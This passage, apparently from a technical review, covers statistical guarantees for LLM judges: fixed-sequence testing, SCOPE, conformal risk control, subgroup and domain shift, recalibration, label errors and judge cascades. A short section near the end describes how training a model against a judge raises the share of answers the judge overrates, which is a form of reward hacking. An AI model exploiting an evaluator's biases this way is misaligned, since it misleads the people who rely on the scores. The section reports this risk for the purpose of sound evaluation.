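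Suppose there are 100 accepted calibration cases and the error limit α is 10%. With five disagreements, the observed rate is 5% and the upper bound is 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With six, the bound is 10.3% and the threshold fails. Equivalently, a judge with a true disagreement rate of exactly 10% would have five or fewer disagreements 5.8% of the time, which is within δ, but six or fewer 11.7% of the time, which exceeds δ.

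A threshold has to accept at least 22 calibration cases to pass, even if the judge agrees with humans on all of them. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would agree on n cases in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 10.9% for 21 cases and 9.8% for 22, so 22 is the smallest number that brings it below 10%.

### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

The bound holds for a single threshold, but the operator wants to test many. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, so an operator who tests a hundred and keeps the loosest one that passes may have a more than 10% chance of choosing an unsafe one. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 thresholds, each test would use δ = 0.001. A threshold that accepts 100 cases could then pass with at most one disagreement instead of five, and a threshold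 with no disagreements would need at least 66 accepted cases instead of 22.

Fixed-sequence testing, which Jung and colleagues take from work on clinical trials, avoids this penalty. The operator lists the thresholds in advance from strictest to loosest, say from 0.999 downwards. At each one, the operator computes the upper bound. If the bound is within the limit, the next threshold gets its turn. At the first failure the search ends, and the last threshold that passed becomes the final one:

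λ̂ = the smallest λ on the list such that R̂⁺(λ′) ≤ α for every λ′ ≥ λ

No correction is needed because an unsafe result requires one particular test to pass by luck. That test is for the first threshold on the list whose true disagreement rate is above the limit. Every earlier threshold is safe, and the search can't select this one or a later one unless this one passes its test. That happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds come afterwards.

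The published proof leaves out the argument about the first unsafe threshold. It shows that the bound holds for a fixed threshold, then substitutes the chosen threshold as if that had also been fixed in advance. The same step would justify taking the loosest passing threshold anywhere on the list, which isn't safe. The missing argument fills this gap, so the guarantee holds for any list of thresholds written down beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, at least a share 1 − α of accepted verdicts agree with people. Jung and colleagues extend the guarantee to several judges by dividing δ among them.

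If fewer than 22 calibration verdicts have a confidence of 0.999 or more, the first test fails automatically and the system accepts nothing. The operator should therefore start the list at a threshold loose enough to accept 22 cases, and should choose it without looking at which verdicts were wrong. Even then, an unlucky failure early in the list ends the search, although looser thresholds might have passed. This reduces coverage, but the error limit still holds.

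### SCOPE's rule

Badshah and colleagues use a less strict rule in SCOPE. Their starting point is exchangeability, the assumption that calibration cases and future cases could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. The aim is to keep selective risk at or below α. With g(x) equal to 1 for an accepted verdict and ℓ equal to 1 for a wrong one, as before, that means

E[ℓ · g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)] ≤ α

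A ratio is awkward to control when the system accepts few cases, because a small denominator makes it jump about. Multiplying both sides by E[g(x)] and rearranging gives an equivalent condition without a ratio:

E[g(x) · (ℓ − α)] ≤ 0

This works like a budget. With α at 10%, each accepted right verdict scores −0.1, each accepted wrong verdict scores +0.9, and each abstention scores 0. A new case can add at most 0.9. If the calibration total is −1 or lower, it will therefore still be negative after the worst possible new case. The rule is

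wrong accepted verdicts − α × accepted verdicts ≤ −1

The operator adds one to the judge's count of mistakes and checks that the total is still within the limit. The final threshold is the loosest one that passes this check. The search continues after a threshold fails, because one wrong verdict can put the errors over the limit and the next nine right verdicts can bring them back within it.

On 100 accepted cases with a 10% limit, SCOPE allows nine errors, while the binomial test allows five. Nine errors pass SCOPE's rule because 9 − 10 = −1, and ten fail because 10 − 10 = 0. The next table shows how many accepted cases each rule needs for a given number of errors, with the same limit and δ = 0.1.

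| Errors | Binomial test | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10 |
| 1 | 38 | 20 |
| 2 | 52 | 30 |
| 5 | 91 | 60 |
| 9 | 140 | 100 |

The two rules differ because they are meant to provide different guarantees. The binomial test is meant to keep the true error at or below 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets. SCOPE is meant to keep the average true error across calibration sets at or below 10%, so one set may lead to a threshold with 8% error and another to one with 12%. A threshold with a true error of 12% that accepts 100 calibration cases would pass the binomial test 1.5% of the time and satisfy SCOPE's rule 23% of the time.

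The binomial guarantee is more useful to an operator who calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months, because a guarantee that holds on average over many calibration draws gives little assurance about a single one. An organisation that recalibrates every week on fresh labels, and cares about its total errors over a year, risks less by relying on the average. The choice also matters less with more labels. On 1,000 accepted cases, the binomial test allows 87 errors and SCOPE allows 99.

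Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with four open judges on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, using 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 random splits for each pairing of judge and benchmark. At a limit of 10%, the average error among accepted test verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 pairings. When the threshold was chosen without the −1, the averages were between 10.1% and 12.4%. SCOPE's averages were so close to 10% that many individual splits must have exceeded the limit, perhaps nearly half.

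SCOPE also accepted more verdicts than the uncorrected rule in most of these tests. With Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, it accepted 24.6% of verdicts, while the uncorrected rule accepted 10.2%. The gain comes from the confidence measure. SCOPE used the average over both answer orders, while the uncorrected rule used the verdict probability from a single order. If both used the same confidence measure, SCOPE could never accept more cases, because its rule is stricter.

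### A gap in the average guarantee

SCOPE's proof has a problem that these tests don't reveal. It assumes exchangeability, so the new case can trade places with any calibration case, and concludes that the new case's expected score equals the average score over all the calibration cases. But the threshold is computed from the calibration cases alone, so swapping the new case with one of them can change the threshold and break this equality.

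The guarantee can fail, for example, when a judge is wrong 12% of the time at every level of confidence. No threshold can bring that judge's error down to the 10% limit, so the only safe choice is to accept nothing. Yet in 28% of calibration sets the ten most confident verdicts will all be right, which is enough for SCOPE to accept some cases. On average, 12% of the verdicts it accepts will be wrong, exceeding the limit. A binomial test that starts with the 22 most confident cases would pass this judge in only 6% of calibration sets, which is within the test's allowance of 10%.

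SCOPE uses conformal risk control, which normally avoids this problem by requiring the loss to be monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case. SCOPE's score isn't monotone, because a stricter threshold can turn an accepted right verdict, worth −0.1, into an abstention, worth 0. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, showed that without monotonicity the risk can exceed its target by an arbitrary amount. The fix it mentions, replacing the losses with monotone versions, would make SCOPE always abstain. Each score would become the highest value it takes at any stricter threshold, so no score would be below 0 and the total could never reach −1.

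How large the excess can be depends on how stable the threshold is. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studied a rule that is the same as SCOPE's but without the −1, and derived a correction for it:

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration cases, and K is the most places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one calibration case is removed. If confidence ranks errors well, the running error rate crosses the limit cleanly and the threshold hardly moves. If the error rate hovers around the limit, as it would for a judge whose confidence is uninformative and whose error is close to 10%, removing one case can move the threshold far. The correction applies to the average score over all cases, so the error among accepted verdicts can exceed α by β divided by coverage. The stated bound omits this division, which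 matters when coverage is low.

Angelopoulos tested the rule on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy. He estimated β by resampling the calibration data and got 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. A high-probability test at δ = 0.1 was much more conservative, and its results varied more between runs. With 1,000 cases, SCOPE's −1 gives a margin of only 0.001 on the average score, which wouldn't have covered a β of 0.006. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also derives limits on how far the risk can exceed its target for bounded losses of this kind.

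With a thousand labels and a judge whose confidence is reasonably informative, the excess is probably between a fraction of a percentage point and about one point. It is most dangerous when the judge's confidence turns out to be worthless, which is also when an operator most needs protection. Measuring AUROC on separate cases first would catch the worst such judges.

### When abstentions count as correct

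Another guarantee sounds much the same and allows far more errors. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, assign a loss of 1 to an accepted wrong verdict and 0 to everything else, including abstentions. A stricter threshold can then only lower the loss, so it is monotone and standard conformal risk control applies. The operator takes the smallest threshold for which

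(wrong accepted verdicts + 1) ÷ (all calibration cases + 1) ≤ α

The denominator counts all cases, accepted or not, so the more the judge abstains, the higher the error rate the rule allows among accepted verdicts. If the calibration set has 100 cases and the judge accepts them all, the rule allows nine errors, the same number as SCOPE. If the set has 200 cases and the judge accepts 100, the rule allows 19 errors, so 19% of the accepted verdicts can be wrong under a nominal limit of 10%.

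| Method | What stays within 10% | Errors allowed in 100 accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test, δ = 0.1 | Error among accepted verdicts, for 90% of calibration sets | 5 |
| SCOPE | Error among accepted verdicts, on average | 9 |
| Abstentions as zero loss | Wrong accepted verdicts as a share of all cases, on average | 9 if the set has 100 cases, 19 if it has 200 |

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies to dialogues from three sources: ESConv (emotional support), MSC (social chat) and DREAM (short everyday conversations from English exams). They report coverage and the share of all pairs for which the method accepted a wrong verdict. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the error rate among accepted verdicts.

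| Judge and dialogues | Coverage | Wrong, share of all pairs | Wrong, share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, ESConv | 81.5% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Single judge, MSC | 34.6% | 10.3% | 29.8% |
| Single judge, DREAM | 46.3% | 9.3% | 20.1% |
| Three votes by one model, ESConv | 97.3% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Three votes by one model, MSC | 49.5% | 9.7% | 19.6% |
| Three votes by one model, DREAM | 56.6% | 8.2% | 14.5% |

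On MSC, the single judge was wrong on 34.6% of the pairs without abstention. When allowed to abstain, it did so on about two thirds of the pairs, and 29.8% of the verdicts it gave were still wrong. An operator who read the 10% limit as the error rate of accepted verdicts would underestimate that rate by a factor of about three.

This guarantee makes sense when people review every abstention and always get it right. The only errors left in the finished dataset are then the wrong verdicts that were accepted, so their share of all cases is the dataset's error rate. The guarantee makes much less sense when the operator discards the abstentions, because the dataset then contains only accepted verdicts, and its error rate is the share of those that are wrong.

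The proof is sound for a single judge and for simple voting, where only the threshold comes from the calibration data. It is weaker for the version that gives each judge in a panel its own threshold. That version fits the ratios between the judges' thresholds on the calibration set, then uses the same cases to choose one overall multiplier. The proof treats the ratios as fixed, but they depend on the calibration cases and not on the new case. This breaks the symmetry between the calibration cases and the new case, much as in SCOPE's proof. Fitting the ratios on separate labelled cases would solve the problem.

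### Does confidence have to rise with agreement?

Jung and colleagues justify testing thresholds from strict to loose by observing that the disagreement rate tends to increase as the threshold falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They plotted GPT-4's agreement with people against its confidence, on Jung and colleagues' data and on 500 further AlpacaEval examples. Agreement didn't always rise with confidence, whether they measured confidence by verdict probabilities or by Simulated Annotators, which averages over prompts with different annotators' examples. With Simulated Annotators, Llama-3-8B's agreement didn't rise steadily on Chatbot Arena either.

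The agreement guarantee still holds in such cases, although Jin and colleagues conclude that they undermine it. The argument about the first unsafe threshold doesn't assume that confidence rises with agreement. It works for any list of thresholds in any order, as long as the operator fixes the order beforehand. A poor order does reduce coverage. If some of the judge's most confident verdicts are wrong, the search stops near the top of the list and never reaches looser thresholds that would have been safe.

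However, experiments have found real failures. Jin and colleagues ran fixed-sequence testing with a target of 85% agreement, 500 calibration cases and δ at 0.1, so at least 90% of runs should have met the target. They used two cascades of open models, both ending with GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows the share of 1,000 runs that met the target, for Simulated Annotators and for their own confidence measure, which they train on labelled cases. HH-RLHF is a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

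| Cascade and confidence measure | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B first, Simulated Annotators | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B first, trained confidence | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| Mistral-7B first, Simulated Annotators | 72.8% | 37.0% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B first, trained confidence | 82.1% | 42.8% | 77.9% | 64.3% |

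If the runs followed the procedure, confidence that fails to rise with agreement can't explain these numbers. Some of the shortfall may come from how success is counted. A threshold with a true agreement of 86% can fall below 85% on a limited number of test cases, and that run counts as a failure even though the guarantee held. But this can't explain the worst result, where both cascades used plain verdict probabilities on HH-RLHF and missed the target in all 1,000 runs while accepting 59% and 72% of the cases. The test should let an unsafe threshold through in at most 10% of runs. Either the calibration cases differed systematically from the test cases, or the implementation departed from the rule, for example by using a default threshold when none passed.

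Whatever the cause, the trained measure ranks verdicts better. It works as follows:

1. Run the judge on each case with many different selections of annotators' examples in the prompt, and record the probability it gives to the first answer each time.
2. Feed these probabilities into a small neural network that outputs a single confidence.
3. Train the network on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and penalise it unless the first scores higher by a margin γ.
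4. Adjust γ during training, because a wide margin separates cases more clearly but is harder to achieve.

With Llama-3-70B as judge, AUROC rose from 0.616 under Simulated Annotators to 0.705 on AlpacaEval, and from 0.605 to 0.681 on TL;DR. However, the method runs the judge 155 times for every new case, once for each possible selection from five annotators with five examples each, while Simulated Annotators needs only five runs. It also needs about 3,000 extra labelled cases per dataset. An operator could instead use those labels to enlarge the calibration set from 500 to 3,500 cases, which would narrow the safety margin.

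Jin and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the trained measure misranks a new pair of cases. Because the bound covers only ranking, it does not directly limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. It also assumes that the training pairs are independent, but the experiments built 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 cases, so they had to use many cases more than once. The agreement guarantee still has to come from a test on separate calibration cases.

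### Choosing among many answers

A judge's confidence becomes less reliable as the number of answers it must choose from grows. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tested this with sets of 5, 10 and 20 answers. They compared 20 confidence thresholds in pairs and calculated how often the stricter threshold gave lower agreement with people. A perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one about 0.5. As the sets grew from five answers to 20, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.34 for Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, and from 0.24 to 0.46 for Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena. In the Llama test with 20 answers, a stricter threshold was hardly better than a looser one.

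One remedy is to make a shortlist first. For each calibration case, the operator records where the judge ranked the answer that people liked best. With n calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the shortlist length is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these ranks. With 99 cases and α at 10%, this is the 90th smallest, so a shortlist of three is long enough if people's favourite was among the judge's top three in 90 of the cases. A new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering of all 100 ranks, so its shortlist contains the favourite with at least 90% probability.

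The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist, and its confidence is the gap between the scores of the best and second-best answers there. Fixed-sequence testing sets a threshold for this gap. It uses only the calibration cases where the shortlist contains the favourite, and limits the error among them to ε. Within the shortlist, confidence behaved much better. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR the ordering score was at most 0.02, even with 20 answers. The combined guarantee is

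agreement among accepted picks ≥ (1 − ε) × (1 − α)

Two limits of 10% thus guarantee only 81% agreement, and an operator who wants 90% has to set both at about 5%. The formula also needs an assumption beyond exchangeability, because the shortlist guarantee covers all cases together, while the final figure covers only the accepted ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that the shortlist misses the favourite less often as the confidence threshold rises, and they support this with measurements. Unlike in plain fixed-sequence testing, the validity of the guarantee depends on this assumption about confidence.

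The operator can avoid this assumption by fixing the shortlist length on one set of labelled cases and running the binomial test on another. If the test counts every wrong final pick among the accepted cases, including those where the favourite was not on the shortlist, it limits the total error directly. Using separate sets also avoids the published method's reuse of the same cases to set the length and test the picks.

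### Intervals for judges that give scores

When a judge rates answers on a scale instead of comparing them, the natural output is a range of scores. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, uses split conformal prediction, which rests on the same ranking argument as the shortlist. For each calibration case, the operator computes the distance between the judge's score ŷ and the human score y. The ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest distance, q̂, sets the width of the interval for every new case:

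interval = [ŷ − q̂, ŷ + q̂]

Under exchangeability, the interval contains the human score with probability at least 1 − α and, if no two distances are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For example, with 99 calibration cases, an α of 10% and a 90th smallest distance of 0.8, a predicted score of 3.6 gives an interval from 2.8 to 4.4. If ratings must be whole numbers, the only valid ratings in that interval are 3 and 4.

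This basic version gives every case an interval of the same width, so an operator can't use the width to decide which cases to escalate. Liu therefore compares nine methods whose intervals vary from case to case, and treats width as a measure of uncertainty. The guarantee still applies to all cases together. If an operator accepts only the cases with narrow intervals, the human score may fall outside the interval in more than 10% of them, just as accepted verdicts can break the limit when abstentions count as correct.

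Liu also combines several judges by averaging the endpoints of their intervals, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. The averaged interval has no guarantee of its own, so he widens it using another 10% of the labelled data, separate from the 40% used to calibrate the individual judges. The weights must also be fixed before this step. The proof then holds because the final calibration cases were not used to build the interval they correct.

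In the experiments, the methods with wide intervals generally reached the 90% target. Some methods with narrower intervals often missed it, with many results below 85%. These results are averages over 30 random splits, and a valid conformal method's average shouldn't fall that far short. The shortfall suggests that those implementations, or the small datasets behind them (about 200 examples for each reasoning task), didn't meet the conditions of the proof. An operator can check for this by holding back some labelled cases from calibration and counting how many of their human scores the intervals contain.

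## Where confidence signals and guarantees fail

The guarantees on human agreement require that calibration cases and future cases be exchangeable, that the human labels be right, and that the judge and its prompt stay the same. Even then, the guarantees cover only the average over accepted verdicts, so the judge can still do badly on a particular group of cases.

### High overall agreement can hide a failing subgroup

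Suppose a system accepts 900 of an AI judge's verdicts on general chat and 100 on legal questions. People agree with 840 of the chat verdicts and 60 of the legal ones. Overall agreement is 90%, but agreement on legal questions is 60%. If legal questions later make up 30% of the accepted verdicts, overall agreement falls to 83%, even though the judge is no worse at either kind of question.

JEV's selective risk of 5.3% at a threshold of 0.9 is such an average. Li and colleagues report that it combines 1.8% on RewardBench, 5.7% on JudgeBench and 6.9% on HaluEval. Larger gaps occur outside judging. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) used a single threshold per benchmark for groups of models that answer exam-style questions together. On law questions and three reasoning subtasks, only 71% to 81% of the accepted answers were right. *Certified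 AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care, with a 5% error limit. Its error rate was 2.9% (180 of 6,133) when the monitor recorded every signal and 7.5% (16 of 213) when no usable pulse signal was available. The guarantee still held because the overall rate was within the limit.

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models answering multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With a threshold for each group, two of the three models never exceeded the limit on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but their coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the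 harder MMLU-Pro, one of these two models abstained on every question and the other still exceeded the limit slightly.

Setting a separate threshold for each group also takes many labelled cases. Salem and colleagues leave out any group with fewer than 30, but 30 may not be enough to pass the test. If the error limit is 10% and a 10% chance of failure is split among five groups, each group needs at least 38 accepted cases with no errors. Salem and colleagues' correction for multiple tests accounts for the number of groups, but not for the 100 thresholds they try within each group before keeping the loosest one that passes. Fixed-sequence testing would fix this. Methods of this kind protect only the groups that the operator defines.

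### Answers from new models and new tasks

Jung and colleagues tested whether their guarantee holds when the judge evaluates answers from unfamiliar models. They divided Chatbot Arena into two sets with no evaluated model in common, calibrated on one and tested on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. At a target of 85% agreement, 91.0% of runs met the target, the same share as without this change in models. Coverage was 55.4% with the change, compared with 63.2% without it.

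This shift was mild. Both sets came from the same website, so the users and their questions were similar, and the judges and prompts did not change. Because the division was random, the harder set was also as likely to be used for calibration as for testing, and calibrating on harder cases errs on the safe side. A real change, such as moving from chat to code, always goes in one direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges of harmful content did much worse, with verdicts falling to near chance on adversarial prompts and on outputs from models that were not used to validate the judges.

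In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a more varied test on small open models that, like JEV, choose from a list of options. They set thresholds by fixed-sequence testing, with a 10% error limit and δ at 0.1, and then changed the data. Some test sets had new topics or a different mix of correct answers. Others had requests that fitted no option, or reordered or reworded options. If nothing important had changed, at most about 3 of the 27 tests should have exceeded the limit. Between 5 and 15 exceeded it when the probability of the chosen option was used as the confidence. A trained score that also used signals such as the gap between the top two options reduced this to between 3 and 5.

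To catch unfamiliar inputs, Saeed and colleagues measured how far each input lay from the familiar data and applied a stricter threshold to distant ones, but this made little difference. Distance predicts error poorly because an easy new task can lie far from the old data, while a familiar-looking question can get a confident wrong answer. They offer no guarantee for shifts absent from the calibration data, and say that none is possible.

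### Harder cases and misleading style

Models' confidence tends to fall more slowly than their accuracy as cases get harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Each model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables gave the true probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Accuracy therefore rose by 82 points from the narrowest range to the widest, while confidence rose by 46.

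When models guessed lifespans, their overconfidence grew with the difficulty of the question. For each extra point of difficulty, it grew by 0.17 points in reasoning models and 0.73 in the others. A threshold set on easy cases will therefore tend to be too loose for hard ones, though guessing lifespans is far from judging answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Li and colleagues found a more specific weakness in JEV, using RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in different writing styles. When both answers had the same style, JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.84. When the worse answer was more elaborately written, this fell to 0.76, and JEV's confident errors multiplied:

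| JEV's confidence | Wrong, same style | Wrong, worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 7 of 136 (5%) | 26 of 151 (17%) |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 13 of 249 (5%) | 26 of 215 (12%) |

A stricter threshold still works on the misleading pairs, but it accepts less than a quarter of them. At 0.99 and above, JEV was wrong on only 5 of the 354 misleading pairs accepted. Pairs that test whether an answer follows explicit formatting instructions are also difficult, with an AUROC of just 0.57.

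No confidence threshold helps with reference-free prose, long answers that the judge must check for false claims without any source text. On 200 such answers, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the time, close to chance, although their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so its confident verdicts were no more reliable than its doubtful ones. On summaries that came with the source document, the same judges agreed with about 69% of the labels. Nobody rechecked the labels for the prose, so label errors may explain part of the result. A threshold borrowed from another task could accept many of these verdicts, while a binomial test on labels from this task would very probably accept none.

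### Recalibrating for a new domain

When confidence is too high on a new task, the operator can correct it with a formula fitted to labelled cases. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T, and Platt scaling has two, a and b:

temperature scaling: logit(new confidence) = logit(old confidence) ÷ T

Platt scaling: logit(new confidence) = a × logit(old confidence) + b

Here logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1.

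*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* is an audit of how well such corrections carry over. It covers 13 judges, eight domains from mathematics to summarisation and 1,176 transfers from one domain to another. The main comparison, with 448 transfers and eight small open judges, gave these results:

| Correction | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
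| Temperature scaling | Old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All domains except the new one | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Correcting with 16 local labels thus helped more than reusing a correction from another domain. But these judges started with an average Brier score of 0.414, and the best correction lowered it to about 0.243, close to the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from making extreme confidences less extreme. Correction is riskier for better judges, which have less room to improve. For four newer judges with seven to nine billion parameters, Platt scaling from the old domain made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling with 16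 local labels lowered it by the same amount. Each transfer had only 24 test cases, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

Li and colleagues' results for JEV also show that calibrating on only a few labels can do harm, even when the task stays the same. They fitted a temperature for each benchmark on a small sample and tested it on other cases from the same benchmark. They scored it by log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily; lower is better.

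| Benchmark | Fitted T | A confidence of 0.90 becomes | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 2.15 | 0.74 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 4.45 | 0.62 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

The correction helped on one benchmark and hurt on two. The RewardBench sample had 64 pairs and the JudgeBench sample had 32, both more than the 16 labels that worked well for the audit's judges. The correction probably did worse here because JEV's probabilities on those benchmarks were already fairly good, and a badly estimated temperature could easily make them worse.

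Better calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions either. One test in the audit accepted verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.5 and penalized each abstention half as much as an error. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 0.5, so coverage fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An operator who recalibrates a judge has to set the threshold again.

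An operator can try to avoid collecting new labels by weighting the old cases. Each old case gets a weight equal to its probability in the new domain divided by its probability in the old one, so that old cases resembling the new ones count for more. If the relation between a case and its correct label has not changed, and the old data include cases that resemble the new ones, the weighted average error on old cases equals the error on new ones. In an artificial test with enough overlap between old and new cases, weighting lowered the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real domains, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. A simple classifier could tell the old and new questions apart almost perfectly, so hardly any old cases were similar enough to the new ones to be given more weight.

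Without labels or further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain. Two domains could have identical questions, answers and judge scores, even though the judge is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method without labels must give the same confidence in both, so that confidence is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

### Labels that share the judge's mistakes

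The guarantees cover agreement with the labels in the calibration set, which can be wrong. Random label errors usually make the operator too cautious. If a judge is right on 95% of pairs and the labels are wrong on a random 10%, they agree on only 86% of pairs, so the judge would fail a 90% target even though its true accuracy meets it. When Li and colleagues corrected the faulty HaluEval labels in a sample of 240 answers, the errors counted against JEV fell from 30 to 10.

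Errors that the judge shares with the labellers are more dangerous than its other errors because they count as agreement. A judge that is right on only 85% of pairs can reach 95% agreement with the labels if the labels are wrong on 10% of pairs and the judge makes the same mistakes.

A preference for certain surface features could cause such shared errors. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave simple predictors the surface form of the answers but not their content. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The votes may still be right, since a better answer may also be longer or better laid out. But a judge could get much of its measured agreement from surface form and then fail on pairs like the misleading ones in RM-Bench. More labels of the same kind would not reveal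 the problem, so the operator needs more careful ones, such as expert checks on a sample of confident verdicts.

### When the judge or its prompt changes

A threshold applies only to the judge and prompt it was set for. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which reports 14,882 judge calls, describes three ways a replacement judge can differ from the old one. It can score everything higher or lower, reward different qualities, or lose the ability to tell good answers from bad. A newer version is not reliably stricter or more lenient.

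The proposed safeguard is for the operator to keep a fixed set of cases from their own task and run the new judge on them before using it. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, recalibration is enough. If the cases now rank in a different order, the operator has to rescore the old material. If the new judge can't tell the cases apart, the operator should not use it.

Smaller changes can also affect a judge's output. Between two rounds of Li and colleagues' data collection, 7 of JEV's 350 verdicts on JudgeBench changed, although the number of correct verdicts changed by only one. In the recalibration audit, the share of replies with no readable confidence ranged from 2% to 11% across prompts that differed in wording but not meaning.

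### Training a model against the judge

Reinforcement learning on the judge's scores breaks exchangeability even if the prompts, the judge and the labelling rules stay fixed. It makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, whether they score well because they are good or because the judge overrates them. The calibration cases came from the model before this training, so they contain too few of the answers that the judge overrates.

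On RM-Bench, when JEV's confidence was 0.9 or more, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was more elaborately written and 7.9% of pairs where the worse answer was. If the second kind makes up a tenth of the accepted pairs, the error rate is 2.1%. If training a model to write answers that JEV prefers raised that share to 70%, the error rate would be 6.0%, and a guarantee of at most 5% error would no longer hold. Badshah and colleagues list strategic behaviour by models among the things that could invalidate SCOPE's guarantee.

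A change in how often the judge recognises good outputs can reverse a comparison between two versions of a model. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), the true share of good outputs rises by two points to 65%, but the judge is three points less likely to recognise the new version's good outputs, so the measured share falls by 0.25 points. A judge would produce this result if it passed 95% of the old version's good outputs, 92% of the new version's and 10% of the bad outputs from either. Judging more outputs would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

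*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes that the operator label a sample of outputs from each new version of the model and test whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they are not, the operator recalibrates or makes no claim about the new version's quality. This check can miss errors that cancel out. A judge may be right on average because it overrates its confident cases and underrates its doubtful ones, and a confidence threshold would then accept the overrated cases.

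### How far fresh labels help

Fresh labels from the current task and model are the most dependable remedy for all these shifts, because they make the calibration cases resemble future ones again. Sixteen labels may improve a badly overconfident judge, but a threshold with a guarantee requires many more. With five errors and a 10% limit, the binomial test requires 91 accepted cases. If the judge accepts half of all cases, that takes about 180 labels, and each group with its own threshold needs about 180 of its own.

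With a looser goal, about 100 labels can be enough. Li and colleagues simulated choosing a threshold for JEV backed by GPT-6, aiming to lose no more than two points of accuracy against GPT-6 alone. With 96 labelled pairs and a safety margin, a single threshold for both RewardBench and JudgeBench missed this goal in about 5% of draws, while separate thresholds missed it in 0.6%. The simulation drew its labels and test cases from the same pool, so it did not cover later changes in the questions or the models, after which the operator needs new labels.

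## Passing cases from cheap judges to stronger ones

Dropping every doubtful verdict can leave a large share of cases without a verdict. Jung and colleagues' Cascaded Selective Evaluation passes a case to a stronger judge when the current one is unsure, and returns no verdict only if the last judge is also unsure. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, and the guarantee of human agreement applies to the accepted verdicts from all the judges combined.

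### Calibrating each judge on the cases it will see

The operator sets the thresholds in the order in which the judges work:

1. Divide δ, the tolerated chance of failure, equally among the judges. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each gets 0.033.
2. Run the first judge on the whole calibration set and find its threshold by fixed-sequence testing, using 0.033 in place of 0.1.
3. Remove the calibration cases that the first judge accepts at this threshold.
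4. Run the next judge on the remaining cases, find its threshold in the same way and remove the cases it accepts.
5. Continue until every judge has a threshold.

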